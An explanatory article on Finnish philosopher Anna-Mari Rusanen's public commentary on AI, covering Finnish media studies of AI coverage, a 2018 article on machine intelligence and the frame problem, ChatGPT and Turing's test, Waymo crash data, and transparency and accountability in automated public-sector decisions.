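# Anna-Mari Rusanen's public commentary on AI in Finnish media

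## Who is Anna-Mari Rusanen, and where has Rusanen spoken about AI?

Anna-Mari Rusanen is a Finnish philosopher of artificial intelligence and a university lecturer in cognitive science at the University of Helsinki. Her research covers the philosophical foundations of AI, how people and machines interact, ethical questions, and the nature of computational explanation (what it means to explain something by the computations behind it). She has also worked for Finland's Ministry of Finance as a specialist on the social and scientific questions that AI raises, and as secretary general of a national expert group that the Ministry set up in 2020. She has written and spoken about AI for the Finnish public since at least 2017.

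An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that a computer follows to turn input into output. A simple example is the procedure for calculating a tax bill. Machine learning means building software that finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by hand. For example, a spam filter can learn to recognize junk mail from thousands of messages that people have already sorted. Generative AI refers to systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or other content on request. Cognitive science, Rusanen's field, studies thinking in humans, animals and machines as information processing.

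### The university, the Ministry and the expert group

Rusanen (2021) argued that AI research has always depended on dialogue between several fields. *Tekoäly tieteenalojen dialogissa* ("AI in the dialogue of the disciplines") appeared in the Finnish science magazine *Tieteessä tapahtuu*. Her first example is the 1956 summer seminar at Dartmouth where the field began, which brought together mathematicians, information theorists, computer scientists, and researchers of behaviour and language. Her second is reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the rewards that follow its actions. Behaviourist psychologists had the basic idea in the early twentieth century, and computer scientists and mathematicians worked out the algorithms in the 1970s and 1980s.

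Rusanen wrote that AI researchers aim to develop systems that act intelligently in general, not to copy human behaviour in particular. The more features engineers build that differ from human information processing, the more research people need on how humans and machines can work together. In her view, governments need that research too, because AI affects health care, working life, public services and education all at once.

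The Ministry set up the expert group to meet that need. Its members discuss topical questions about AI and digitalisation and take positions on proposed measures, including plans for regulation. In September 2020 the group held a seminar on the future that AI and algorithms would bring, and its members turned the panel discussions into the set of articles that Rusanen's piece opens. Rusanen, the group's own secretary general, judged about a year in that its work had already proved valuable, but she names no law or decision that the group changed.

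Her 2021 byline listed all three roles: lecturer, Ministry specialist and secretary general. It is less clear which of them she still holds in late 2026. An undated profile on MOOC.fi, a site for open online courses, names Rusanen as the responsible teacher of the *Ethics of AI* course and lists the lectureship and the Ministry post in the present tense. Two other undated profiles, a speaker biography for The Shift and MyData's conference page *Anna-Mari Rusanen*, mention the lectureship and a link to FCAI, the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence, but not the Ministry. The Shift's biography adds that she is a principal investigator in a research group on the philosophy of intelligent cognitive systems. The lectureship is the best documented of her posts, since all four sources list it. The last firm date for the Ministry post and the secretary generalship is 2021, though an omission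 from a speaker biography is weak evidence that either has ended.

### The public record

Rusanen's known contributions to public discussion fall into these groups:

- **Articles.** 2018: an article on machine intelligence. 2021: the essay in *Tieteessä tapahtuu*.
- **Interviews.** From 2017 onwards: interviews with universities' own publications.
- **Panels and public discussions.** 12 January, year unstated: "Fact or fiction: Will AI save us?", at the Night of Science. 7 November, year unstated: "Tekoäly nyt" ("AI now"), at Think Corner in Helsinki. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022: a panel on ChatGPT.
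- **Talks.** Undated: a session called "Ethical and Inclusive AI" at a MyData conference, on a Thursday afternoon; an appearance at The Shift; a slide deck.

The year of the Think Corner event is unknown. HIIT's announcement, *"Tekoäly nyt" in Think Corner*, gives only the day, the topic (the fundamentals of AI), the language (Finnish) and the names of the other two speakers, Jaakko Lehtinen and Hannu Toivonen.

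Una Europa's panel at the Night of Science is better documented. Saana, a member of the university alliance's local team, wrote about it on a University of Helsinki blog. Rusanen began by correcting the headline question. She said people should ask whether the developers of AI will save us, since AI is still "only" a tool. The philosopher Raul Hakli wondered whether people might lose the skill of thinking if machines took over their reasoning. Rusanen replied that tools have always extended human skills, as writing extended memory and eyeglasses extended the senses, and that using them does not necessarily make people duller. She did see a challenge for schools in teaching children to use the new technology in a meaningful way. The blog post is a summary from memory or notes, so her exact wording is uncertain, but it gives an idea of how she speaks to a general audience.

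Searches found no article or programme featuring Rusanen from Yle, the public broadcaster, or from *Helsingin Sanomat*, one of Finland's largest newspapers, although an interview may well exist in a broadcast archive or behind a paywall. This account of her commentary therefore relies on the magazine articles, university interviews, slides and event reports. Most of these reach people who already follow research, a much smaller audience than that of the evening news.

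### Who explains AI to Finns

National media have turned to people other than Rusanen to explain AI. When the leaders of the main parties debated AI on Yle in February 2019, the commentators were Lehtinen, a professor at FCAI, and the philosopher Maija-Riitta Ollila, according to FCAI's *Finnish political leaders discuss the future of AI on Yle*. In March 2026 Yle interviewed Hertta Vuorenmaa, a researcher of working life, about AI and jobs, and the interview ran online and in the evening television news (Aalto University, *Hertta Vuorenmaa interviewed by YLE on the future of work*, 2026). In October 2026 the weekly *Suomen Kuvalehti* ran an interview with the "AI philosopher" Pii Telakivi, who sees a neoliberal ideology behind smart rings and watches and thinks that constant attention to one's own body can hide wider social structures (Rossi, *Älysormusten ja -kellojen takana on uusliberalistinen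 ideologia, sanoo tekoälyfilosofi*, 2026).

So philosophers do get a hearing. *Sähköä ja alkemiaa* ("Electricity and alchemy"), by Slotte Dufva and Mertala (2021), includes some counts of how often. The title combines two slogans from 2017, when a Finnish government report called AI "the new electricity" and two machine learning researchers compared their own field to alchemy.

Slotte Dufva and Mertala chose Yle because its website is among the most visited in Finland and the public trusts its news. They searched only for the word *tekoäly* (artificial intelligence) because a reader may not connect "machine learning" or "neural network" with AI unless the article does. They started with 12 articles from May and June 2020, read some of them separately, compared their interpretations and built a coding scheme. They then widened the period to 1 February to 31 July and stopped when further articles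 added nothing new. The final sample was 45 articles by 37 writers.

As an expert they counted any person or body that explained what AI is, what it can do or what follows from it. That gave 80 experts:

| Who spoke | Share of the 80 experts |
|---|---|
| **By gender** | |
| Men | 55% (44) |
| Women | 14% (11) |
| Impersonal voices, such as universities, companies and cities | 31% (25) |
| **By sector, three largest groups** | |
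| Commercial actors | 34% |
| Researchers | 27% |
| Political actors | 17% |

Slotte Dufva and Mertala concluded that men from business and industry get to speak about AI most often. They counted gender and sector separately and gave no figure for businessmen, so their numbers don't fully support that conclusion. The gender imbalance is clear, though, since one in five of the 55 individuals was a woman. They note that this is lower than the share of just under 30 per cent found in an earlier study of experts on all subjects in Finnish media. Most of the researchers came from technical fields, and Slotte Dufva and Mertala asked for a wider range because AI also raises ethical questions that call for philosophical reflection. Rusanen, a philosopher in a cognitive science department, roughly fits that request.

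The choice of speaker affected what readers learned. Company representatives described their own products, and nobody in the articles assessed their claims. A manager at the consultancy Accenture, for instance, called a chatbot for municipal services a learning and "very intuitive" system. Where an article had two experts, they tended to agree. In a story on insurance priced by activity data, a life insurer's chief executive and a machine learning researcher both played down customers' worries about data collection. Exceptions included an article in which a maker of smart rings and a professor of medicine were hopeful about detecting coronavirus infections early, but an infectious disease doctor doubted it.

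Most of the coverage was about real, limited technology. Of the experts whose descriptions Slotte Dufva and Mertala could classify by type of AI, 84 per cent described narrow AI, which performs well only on a precisely defined kind of task, and 73 per cent of the descriptions concerned existing uses. The wording was more of a problem. In one headline, food parcels travelled "by AI" in Turku, but in the article, software worked out possible delivery routes and a person chose among them. Slotte Dufva and Mertala also found that nearly every picture of the future was a faster and cheaper version of the present.

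The sample covers half a year of one outlet, and the authors inferred gender from names and photographs. They say it cannot describe the Finnish debate as a whole, though its results match those of earlier Finnish and foreign studies. It also predates ChatGPT by more than two years, so it is poor evidence of who speaks in the debate now.

*Testaa, tuletko tekoälyn huijaamaksi* ("Test whether AI will fool you"), Erkkilä's (2025) master's thesis in ethnology at the University of Turku, covers Finnish news stories about AI from the period after ChatGPT's release. Erkkilä asked four newsrooms for their most read AI stories from April 2023 to April 2024. Only Yle supplied a list, and 45 of its 50 articles were usable. The thesis takes its title from the second most read article on that list. For *Helsingin Sanomat* and the tabloids *Ilta-Sanomat* and *Iltalehti*, Erkkilä searched for every inflected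 form of *tekoäly* and took 45 articles from each. Erkkilä sorted all 180 articles by theme, then picked 38 for close analysis and grouped them under four discourses, or recurring ways of talking about AI. Fourteen concerned negative consequences such as scams, surveillance and job losses, 11 concerned development, nine concerned authenticity and creativity, and four concerned control.

Erkkilä found more negative discourses than positive ones, and the negative ones used harsher language. The articles also contradicted each other about what AI can do. Some described it taking people's jobs or nearly destroying the world, while others showed it mostly making mistakes. Erkkilä suspects that this mixture may weaken readers' sense of control over the technology, but the thesis contains no interviews with readers that could confirm this. The articles rarely discussed how unevenly AI's benefits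 and harms are spread between groups of people, or how much energy AI consumes.

The Yle material is the strongest because it reflects which stories people opened. Yle's ten most read AI stories are all among the 38. Six are about negative consequences, four are about authenticity, and none fall under development. The top story, with 367,000 page views, was about a flawless TikTok star called Milla-Sofia whose account belonged to a 44-year-old man from Vantaa. The material from the other three outlets is weaker because the articles came from search engine results and their readership is unknown. Erkkilä was also the only person who judged the tone of the coverage. By Erkkilä's reading, *Iltalehti* dwelt on risks, and the first clearly positive article was 31st in its results, while *Helsingin Sanomat* was mostly neutral and had most of the business coverage.

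Erkkilä did not count experts, so the thesis cannot show whether the pattern of 2020 has changed. Its appendix lists the headlines of all 180 articles. Two headlines in *Helsingin Sanomat* name Finnish AI researchers: Samuel Kaski, on AI for health care, and Toivonen, Rusanen's fellow speaker at Think Corner, on how romantic ideas about technology have blinded company managers and the media. No headline names Rusanen, but she may have been interviewed for one of the articles, since the appendix does not list interviewees.

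## Can machines be intelligent, and how far do their abilities reach?

Rusanen's fullest known account of machine intelligence is a short article she wrote with two colleagues in cognitive science at the University of Helsinki, where Otto Lappi was a docent, Rusanen a postdoctoral researcher and Jami Pekkanen a doctoral student. In *Tekoäly ja ihmiskognitio* ("AI and human cognition"), published in *Tieteessä tapahtuu*, Lappi, Rusanen and Pekkanen (2018) defined intelligence, described where machines fell short of it and asked what the latest successes proved. The article grew out of "AI and philosophy", an event that the Philosophical Society of Finland and others held on 25 October 2017. None of its claims is marked as Rusanen's alone.

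### A definition of intelligence

People often describe AI as machines doing things that require intelligence, such as playing board games or planning routes. Lappi and two colleagues point out that this leaves open what intelligence is. Psychologists often mean general mental ability, which they measure with standard reasoning tasks. An IQ of 100 is the average score for the reference population. Lappi and colleagues set this meaning aside because AI researchers want machines that can cope with tasks that need intelligence, rather than machines with the highest possible test scores.

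Test scores also leave out abilities that few people think of as intelligent, such as sight. Work on computer vision showed researchers of human cognition how much seeing involves, even though it feels as if we simply open our eyes. We have to recognize complicated patterns, combine information from several senses, and coordinate what we see with what we do.

Their own definition of intelligence is flexible and purposeful action in a complex, changing and partly unpredictable environment. They use the word "cognition" for the processes that produce intelligent behaviour. The definition ties intelligence to the relation between an agent and its surroundings. Chess demands more intelligence than noughts and crosses because it is more complex. The environment must also be partly predictable, since otherwise there would be nothing to learn or anticipate. The Finnish word for "purposeful", *tarkoituksenmukainen*,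 means suited to a purpose, so the definition doesn't require a machine to have wishes of its own.

The definition does not include consciousness. Lappi and colleagues contrast cognitive science with loose metaphors ("the brain is like a computer") and with everyday musing about whether a machine can "really" think, be conscious or understand language. They say such musing starts from intuitions about the mind, while cognitive science has exact concepts and methods that apply equally to a person and a program. They call it the only field that looks at humans and AI systems from exactly the same point of view, though they don't compare it with any other field.

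*Kuinka ihmismieli vääristää keskustelua tekoälyn riskeistä ja etiikasta* ("How the human mind distorts discussion of the risks and ethics of AI") supports their distrust of intuition. In it, Laakasuo, Visala and Palomäki argue that people sort the world into categories that come naturally to them, and that AI fits these badly. They think this explains many of the faulty inferences people make about the ethics of AI.

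The everyday question may still deserve an answer. According to the philosophical article *Voiko kone ajatella* (2019) ("Can a machine think"), the question in its title means systematically different things from the scientific and the everyday point of view, and one task of philosophy is to reconcile the two where it can. If so, the 2018 definition settles what a researcher is asking about but has no bearing on whether there is any experience behind a machine's answers, which is a different question.

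### Chess pieces and sandwiches

AI researchers were very optimistic at first. The mathematician John McCarthy and two fellow organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth seminar wrote in their grant application that ten people could work out in two months how to simulate language learning or concept formation. Lappi and colleagues explain why this proved so much harder, starting from the difference between well-defined and open problems.

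In a well-defined problem, the rules determine in advance what can happen. Games are the usual example. Early AI programs applied rules written by people, and they suited such problems because speed and computing power matter a great deal there. The text therefore describes it as understandable that chess programs caught up with human players and beat them in "only" 40 years.

They add, however, that the best chess programs win as long as they don't have to move the pieces themselves. To pick up a knight, a machine needs to estimate its size, shape, colour, mass and friction, as well as the position of the board, the distances and the angles. Boards differ in size, and the pieces may be wooden or pixels on a screen. The rules of chess don't help with any of this, so a well-defined problem becomes an open one. Human players move the pieces without thinking, but this was hard for rule-based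 programs, and the authors wrote that it was still hard for the AI of 2018.

To solve an open problem, an agent has to decide what the problem is, limit the possibilities it considers and choose a strategy. All of that depends on telling what is relevant from what is not, which the authors call the frame problem. (The term originally referred to the narrower problem of stating in logic everything that an action leaves unchanged.) Nobody can list in advance everything that might matter. A chess player reaching for a knight, for example, ignores the colour of the tablecloth but notices a full glass beside the board.

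Uncertainty makes things worse. In chess it comes only from the opponent's possible choices, which a program can manage. Outside the game it has many more sources, and they are harder to take into account.

The early programs also learned little and couldn't apply what they had learned to other tasks. Even the most ingenious rule-based chess program can't play poker, let alone renovate a house or make a sandwich, while a human world champion can do all three. Such a system is narrow AI because of this limitation. Lappi and colleagues presented these as problems that researchers had not yet solved, but did not argue that machines could never solve them.

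### What AlphaGo Zero showed

Machine learning partly changed this from the 1980s onwards. A learning program builds a compact internal model from its training data and uses it to draw conclusions about new cases. Lappi and colleagues called the five to ten years before 2018 a golden age of narrow AI, thanks mainly to deep learning. Deep learning passes data through layers of processing, which at the time numbered from a few to a few dozen. In a board game, earlier layers can represent concrete features, such as where the pieces stand, and later layers more abstract ones, such as the strategic balance.

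AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, combined deep learning with reinforcement learning to play the board game Go. It learned by playing against itself, without expert games to imitate, and adjusted its network based only on whether it had won or lost. It found strategies that human players had not come up with in thousands of years. Its developers called it superhuman because it had surpassed people without using them as a model. According to the 2018 paper, a backgammon program, TD-Gammon, had done the same in the 1990s and led players to doubt openings they had thought were the best.

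Go has far more legal moves than chess, so programs that calculate sequences of moves run into trouble sooner, and seeing which moves are worth considering matters more. Lappi and colleagues asked whether AlphaGo Zero's success meant that machines were approaching human intelligence in this subtle skill, and whether it opened the way to machines that could make sandwiches at a hot dog stand or drive a car.

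They didn't answer yes or no, but they stressed how different those tasks are. Traffic has laws and the rules taught in driving schools, but interpreting them requires knowing the laws of physics and the informal customs of the road. They also rejected teachers' frequent use of a sandwich recipe to explain what an algorithm is, because following a recipe takes a lot of knowledge that it leaves out. For example, a recipe may tell the cook to butter the bread without mentioning that frozen butter will tear it.

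AlphaGo Zero had the advantage that the rules of Go are complete, every game ends in a clear result, and losing a game does no harm. Its success was good evidence that a machine can learn what is relevant under those conditions, but weak evidence about tasks that lack them, such as those in a kitchen or on a street.

### Joining two kinds of thinking

The same independence from human thinking worried the authors. They expected companies to equip consumer products, services and weapons with programs that learn on their own and find solutions foreign to human thought. Machines that process information differently from humans might then drive cars, decide on home loans, plan the care of dying patients or fly swarms of fighter aircraft.

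Lappi and colleagues wrote that many people, including Google and Elon Musk, were concerned about the risks of combining human and machine thinking. They mentioned communication problems and possible systematic biases. For example, a treatment program may not be transparent enough for a doctor to follow how it reaches its advice. They called for more basic research on how different cognitive systems work and how to fit them together. They described no case in which such a combination had failed, so the passage is better read as a reason for research than as a finding. Rusanen repeated the reasoning under her own name in 2021, so it is the part of the article that is easiest to attribute to her.

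### ChatGPT and Turing's definition

In 2023, *Tieteessä tapahtuu* published a bolder article than the 2018 one, about language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *Älykästä paskapuhetta* ("Intelligent bullshit"), Renne Pesonen and Samuli Reijula (2023) argued that ChatGPT was the first AI system that met Alan Turing's definition of intelligence, or at least came very close. As they put Turing's 1950 idea, we should regard a machine as intelligent if we can't tell its conversation from a human's. Pesonen was a researcher in philosophy at Tampere University, and Reijula was a lecturer in theoretical philosophy at Helsinki.

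They were sceptical of AI until autumn 2022. Their experience with customer service chatbots had convinced them that the only sensible thing to do with one was to ask for a human. ChatGPT startled them because it produced coherent text on any subject, and even its mistakes seemed human, as if it were remembering things and sometimes mixing them up.

Much of their argument concerns how people think. Most human reasoning is unconscious, yet those who deny that a language model is intelligent often assume that intelligence requires consciousness. Pesonen and Reijula cite an experiment at Lund University in which people rated how far they agreed with political statements. The researchers secretly changed some of the answers and asked participants to explain them. In about half of the cases, the participants noticed nothing and fluently defended opinions they had not given. Creativity also consists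 mostly of combining what already exists, as Thomas Edison's laboratory did with known technologies. Critics who fault a chatbot for shallow or formulaic text therefore hold it to a standard that most people fail to meet.

That is a good reply to the claim that a machine must be conscious to be intelligent. It is weaker support for the claim that ChatGPT passes Turing's test, because Pesonen and Reijula rely on their own impressions and ran no trial in which judges tried to tell the program from a person. They also say they don't consider ChatGPT intelligent in a fully human way.

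By the 2018 definition, too, a program that keeps answering appropriately is behaving intelligently, whether or not it is conscious. Pesonen and Reijula give a very similar definition before they turn to Turing, describing intelligence as the ability to act purposefully in an environment that is only partly predictable. A conversation is such an environment because it is complex, it changes with every reply, and neither side can fully predict the other.

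The two tests treat mistakes differently. Pesonen and Reijula concede that a chatbot's fluent answers often hide serious factual errors. Such errors needn't reveal the machine in Turing's test, since people make them too, but they don't help someone who needs the right answer. Turing's test also takes place entirely in conversation, while the 2018 definition was meant to cover every kind of action, including handling chess pieces. By that definition, the ChatGPT of early 2023 was intelligent to a considerable degree in conversation, but this proved little about what it could do elsewhere.

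Children learn language by doing things with other people, such as following a carer's gaze, taking turns and learning who does what in a shared task. The philosophers Pesonen and Reijula were also unsure how human-like a machine's intelligence could become if it learned only from collections of text and images. They expected this to change as systems took in sound and video and as robots began to share in daily chores.

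It is unknown whether Rusanen would agree with any of this. She took part in a panel on ChatGPT, but searches found no statement by her on whether language models are intelligent, and none on AI hype or superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). Her remark at the Night of Science that AI is still "only" a tool doesn't settle whether she considers it intelligent, since a tool could meet the 2018 definition. The article may not reflect her present view either, because the three authors wrote it almost five years before ChatGPT came out.

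### Driving as a test

Driving is a good test of the 2018 limits because the authors chose it and there is now a lot of data on it. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, provides more than half a million rides a week on American city streets, according to Sataua (2026) in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Both Waymo and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, have compared the company's crashes with those of human drivers. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) and TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) report the institute's results.

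| | Waymo's analysis | The institute's study |
|---|---|---|
| **Period** | Through June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
| **Driverless miles** | More than 270 million | About 50 million |
| **All crashes** | – | 68% fewer (1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers) |
| **Crashes causing injury** | 82% fewer | – |
| **Crashes causing serious injury or death** | 95% fewer | – |
| **Crashes injuring pedestrians** | 93% fewer | – |

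The institute's study carries more weight because Waymo did not conduct it. Its results point the same way as the company's, but they vary by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent higher, though Eric Teoh, one of the researchers, told ABC7 San Francisco that there was too little data from Austin for a fully accurate comparison. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautions that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so data from old miles may be a poor guide to the present system.

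These figures are evidence against a strong reading of the 2018 article. City traffic is full of informal customs, yet a machine now drives in it and crashes much less often than people do.

The failures of November 2026 are closer to the kind the paper is about. On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred its driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every city where it offered them. It said the incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

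Similar incidents in May had led to an earlier restriction. Waymo made corrections and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, but the cars kept entering construction zones, according to the department, Sataua reports.

A road closure is an official restriction, so the cars broke more than an unwritten custom. But roadworks change how lanes can be used, and patrol cars moving slowly across a freeway aren't ordinary slow traffic to pass. A driver has to notice that the usual rules no longer apply, which is close to the frame problem as described in the 2018 article. The cause may also have been simpler, such as a fault in how the cars detect cones or signs, so the fit with the article is suggestive at best.

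The good crash figures and the bad incidents are compatible. Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San José State University, objected that the institute's study counted only crashes. It leaves out unsafe driving that doesn't lead to a collision, as well as the jam that Waymo cars caused in San Francisco on the Fourth of July. The study's data also end before November 2025, when Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California.

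People also still do part of the work. Waymo decides where its cars may go. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the company had 13 operating areas and allowed freeway driving in five of them. In the terms of the 2018 article, the company limits the problem before the car starts to solve it. Remote staff can also step in when a car gets into trouble. Reimer told Sataua that this "is not autonomous driving" but a highly automated system with many people behind the scenes. Passengers could better judge how far to trust the cars, Reimer said, if companies were open about their limits. This division of work is a practical example of the human-machine cooperation that Lappi and colleagues wanted researchers to study.

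### General-purpose models and robots

The contrast between a chess program and a champion who can also play poker is now the most dated point. It was true of rule-based programs and of most learning systems in 2018. A single language model now writes about almost any subject, and the best models do original research in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, according to AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). The hypothesis held that the worst-case time needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with the size of the puzzle, whatever method is used.

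Mathematics is well defined in that fixed rules determine whether a proof is correct. But nobody can try every possible proof, so a mathematician has to see which ideas are relevant, much as a Go player has to see which moves are. The result is therefore stronger evidence than AlphaGo Zero that machines can find what matters in an enormous space of possibilities. It is not evidence that they can do physical tasks, such as picking up a chess knight.

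On that point the 2018 article holds up better. In Aalto University's March 2026 podcast *TIEDETTA VAI TARINAA jakso 2* ("Science or story, episode 2"), the host Suvi said she had understood that moving chess pieces in varied surroundings would still be very hard for a machine, decades after machines beat people at chess. Her guest Arno, a machine learning researcher, did not dispute this. He called it an irony of AI research, since researchers in the 1950s had taken winning at chess as the mark of an intelligent machine. The qualification "in varied surroundings" matters because a robot arm built for one board and one set of pieces avoids most of the difficulties on the 2018 list. A remark in a podcast is much weaker evidence than a test of current robots would be.

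## Who should answer for decisions made with algorithms?

In November 2019 Rusanen and Juuso Ouli, a colleague at the Ministry of Finance, spoke about the use and ethics of AI to Digi arkeen (roughly "digital into everyday life"), a board that advised the Ministry on putting public services online. They had half an hour, according to the agenda, Valtiovarainministeriö's *Digi arkeen -neuvottelukunnan 6/2019 kokous* (2019). A summary of the board's work, Valtiovarainministeriö's *Digi arkeen -neuvottelukunnan toiminnan kooste* (2019), lists 17 civil society organisations, five researchers and four ministries as members. The organisations included associations for people with impaired sight, older people and consumers, so most of the audience represented users of public services.

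Rusanen's subject was transparency, meaning how well a given person can understand the way a system reaches its results. Her slides, *Läpinäkyvyydestä* ("On transparency") (Rusanen, 2019), are dated 13 November and are in the same file of the government's project register as the board's papers. She probably showed them at the meeting the next day. They are brief notes for a talk, so some of her reasoning is implicit.

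### Transparent to whom?

Rusanen began with how widely transparency is endorsed. Citing Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), she said that 75 of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines mention it. The correct number is 73. The study collected guidelines from companies, governments and other bodies, including three from Finland, and found transparency in more of them than any other principle. Her error raises the share from 87 to 89 per cent, which does not affect her point.

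However, Jobin and colleagues counted explainability, communication and disclosure under the same heading, and the documents differed on what developers should disclose. Some called for the source code, others for the limits of the system or the name of whoever was responsible for it. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main supporters of audits, while companies proposed most of the technical solutions. Rusanen noted on the same slide that the principle has many formulations.

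Her main distinction comes from *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009), in which the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys discusses opacity, the opposite of transparency, in scientific computing. He called a process opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every element of it that matters for judging the result. A process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Most simulations are essentially opaque to humans, because a computer carries out too many steps, too quickly, for anyone to check.

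Rusanen distinguished two kinds of transparency. The first concerns what people could see in principle, and she gave certain deep neural networks as examples of systems that nobody can see into. The second, which she called *hahmotettavuus* ("graspability"), depends on the observer, because a system that is clear to one person may baffle another.

The two schemes don't match exactly. Humphreys defined both kinds of opacity relative to a particular knower, so even essential opacity depends on human limits as well as on the machine. Rusanen's wording makes essential opacity sound like a property of the machine alone. Under Humphreys's very strict test, not knowing one element is enough to make a process opaque, though he remarked that readers could define partial opacity for themselves. Graspability comes in degrees, which makes it more useful for public services, where officials have to decide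 whether to rely on large computer systems even though almost all of them are opaque by the strict test.

Some opacity is deliberate. Poland's STIR system gives bank accounts a risk rating for the tax authorities, who can have a suspicious account blocked for 72 hours. Mileszyk and Tarkowski (2020) explain in *Automating Society Report 2020* that anyone who discloses its algorithm without permission can go to prison for up to five years. Publishing the algorithm would end that kind of opacity, at least for people able to follow it. Publishing a neural network would help much less, because even its developers can see every number in it and still not know why it gave a particular answer.

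Rusanen, a cognitive scientist, was interested in what makes a system understandable. People share limits on memory, attention and reasoning but differ in language, culture and expertise. She wrote that people generally find a process transparent if it resembles a kind of thinking they already know, or if someone can translate it into one. Designers therefore often try to make systems feel more familiar, for example with visualisations. Another approach is to teach people more about algorithms. The slides do not compare how well these methods work. A familiar-looking display may also convince users that they understand a process that works quite differently from what they see.

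One slide is headed "From transparency to the 'you know what you are doing' principle". Rusanen didn't define the principle, but she reasoned on a later slide that if we rely on a system, our action must be transparent, and therefore traceable. The principle most naturally means that people who rely on a system should understand it well enough to answer for what they do with it. This requires less than full transparency, since an official needn't follow every calculation. But publishing code isn't enough, because the official also has to know when the system is likely to be wrong.

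### One benefit decision, four people

As an example of why this matters, Rusanen gave automated decision-making by public authorities, in which software makes or largely determines decisions about people, such as those on taxes or benefits. She said that programmers, users, officials and lawmakers need different kinds of transparency, but she did not work through a specific case.

Suppose a benefit is open to people who earn less than €2,000 a month. An applicant normally earns €1,800 but received an extra €600 in holiday pay in June. The computer program counts only the latest month's income, €2,400, and refuses the application.

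The programmer needs to be able to trace the refusal to the line that reads the latest month's income. A log of the data and rules the program used would be enough. Knowing whether the rule is fair, or even lawful, takes different expertise.

The official does not need the code but has to know that the program looks at a single month, because otherwise a summer refusal will not look suspicious. The official also needs the time and authority to change the result, since knowing about the flaw does little for the applicant otherwise.

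It is useful for the applicant to know that the program counted €2,400, that the limit is €2,000, and how to challenge the decision. Finnish law already required much of this in 2019. Ouli and Rusanen's companion slides, JulkICT's *Tekoälyn läpinäkyvyys ja julkinen hallinto* (2019) ("The transparency of AI and public administration"), list the relevant duties. An authority must state in clear language which facts affected its decision and which provisions it applied. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), it must usually also tell people about the logic behind an automated decision.

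If lawmakers write only "monthly income" in a statute, someone else has to choose between the latest month and an average, and that choice may fall to a programmer. Lawmakers therefore need to know which parts of a law will need interpretation when it is turned into software, and roughly how many people each interpretation would affect.

Parliament can demand openness about code, as it did for Finland's basic income experiment. The government's bill said that Kela, the social insurance institution, would publish the commands used to pick the participants. Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee wanted this duty written into the law itself. According to JulkICT, the final act required Kela to publish the commands before the experiment began. This let outsiders with programming skills check the selection. But drawing a random sample is simple, and publishing the code of a learned model would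 tell them much less.

### Responsibility when a system errs

In the invented case, responsibility for the mistake could lie with the programmer who chose the month, the official who let the refusal through, the agency that ordered the program or the parliament that left the term vague. In a 2021 interview, FCAI's *What are the ethics of artificial intelligence?*, Rusanen said that we have to decide who is responsible when a system makes a mistake or has unexpected consequences, but she did not say who it should be. The 2018 article raised similar worries about machines that decide on loans, care and weapons.

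A Finnish government report in the files of parliament (Eduskunta, 2018) had already said that humans must remain responsible for decisions made by machines, but that principle doesn't specify which person is responsible.

Koulu, Mäihäniemi and colleagues (2019) examined the problem for the Prime Minister's Office in *Algoritmi päätöksentekijänä?* ("The algorithm as decision-maker?"). Finnish officials can face criminal charges, damages claims and workplace discipline for their decisions, although in practice the authority they work for usually pays any compensation. When a system uses a learned model, it is hard to show how it reached its result, which makes it hard to locate the error and prove that an official neglected a duty. Many organisations also help build and maintain such systems. Koulu and colleagues warned that responsibility may become so divided that nobody clearly holds it,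 which weakens the legal protection of the person affected.

They found the position clearer where software only advises. An official who makes a decision with the support of a forecast is responsible for getting the decision right. This fits Rusanen's principle closely, but it can be unfair to officials who had no say in choosing the system and no training in its weaknesses. The research project AUTO-WELF (2025) found that welfare automation often shifts caseworkers' tasks and responsibilities, and that caseworkers have to keep adjusting their work to new systems. Holding officials responsible is reasonable only if their employer also gives them the means to disagree with the software.

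Rusanen's own remedy starts earlier, at the design stage. She said in the interview that ethics is not "window dressing" for a finished product and that an ethical adviser's signature at the end is not enough. She said developers should consider at every design meeting whom the product affects, how to protect those people's rights and what consequences they may face. The income example supports this, because asking about holiday pay is easy while the rules are being drafted, but correcting a mistake is much harder once thousands of people have received refusals. However, developers have no democratic mandate to decide what counts as income, and a company can hold the right meetings and still build a harmful product. The interview includes no evidence on how often such discussions change a design.

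She was blunter about business, saying that many companies promote moral regulation within the EU but "have no qualms" about selling products to China for mass surveillance. She called this hypocrisy. She said some Finnish companies also had room for improvement but named none, so nobody can check the claim against a particular firm's sales. The accusation of hypocrisy holds for a company that defends the EU's rules on human rights grounds, since people in China have the same rights, but it is weaker for one that supports the rules only because they give every competitor in Europe the same obligations.

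### The neighbour and the forecast

A few months later Rusanen raised a harder case in FCAI's *Artificial intelligence is a good servant but a poor master*, an article by journalist Mia Paju from the University of Helsinki's magazine. The South Karelia Social and Health Care District had run a pilot that used data to evaluate whether families needed child welfare or mental health services. Rusanen asked how much access the government should have to people's private lives, even with the best intentions. The article also raises the opposite worry, that an authority might be guilty of negligence if it had data pointing to a problem and did nothing. Rusanen said one of the core questions is whether it matters if data analytics evaluates the need for child welfare "instead of the lady next door".

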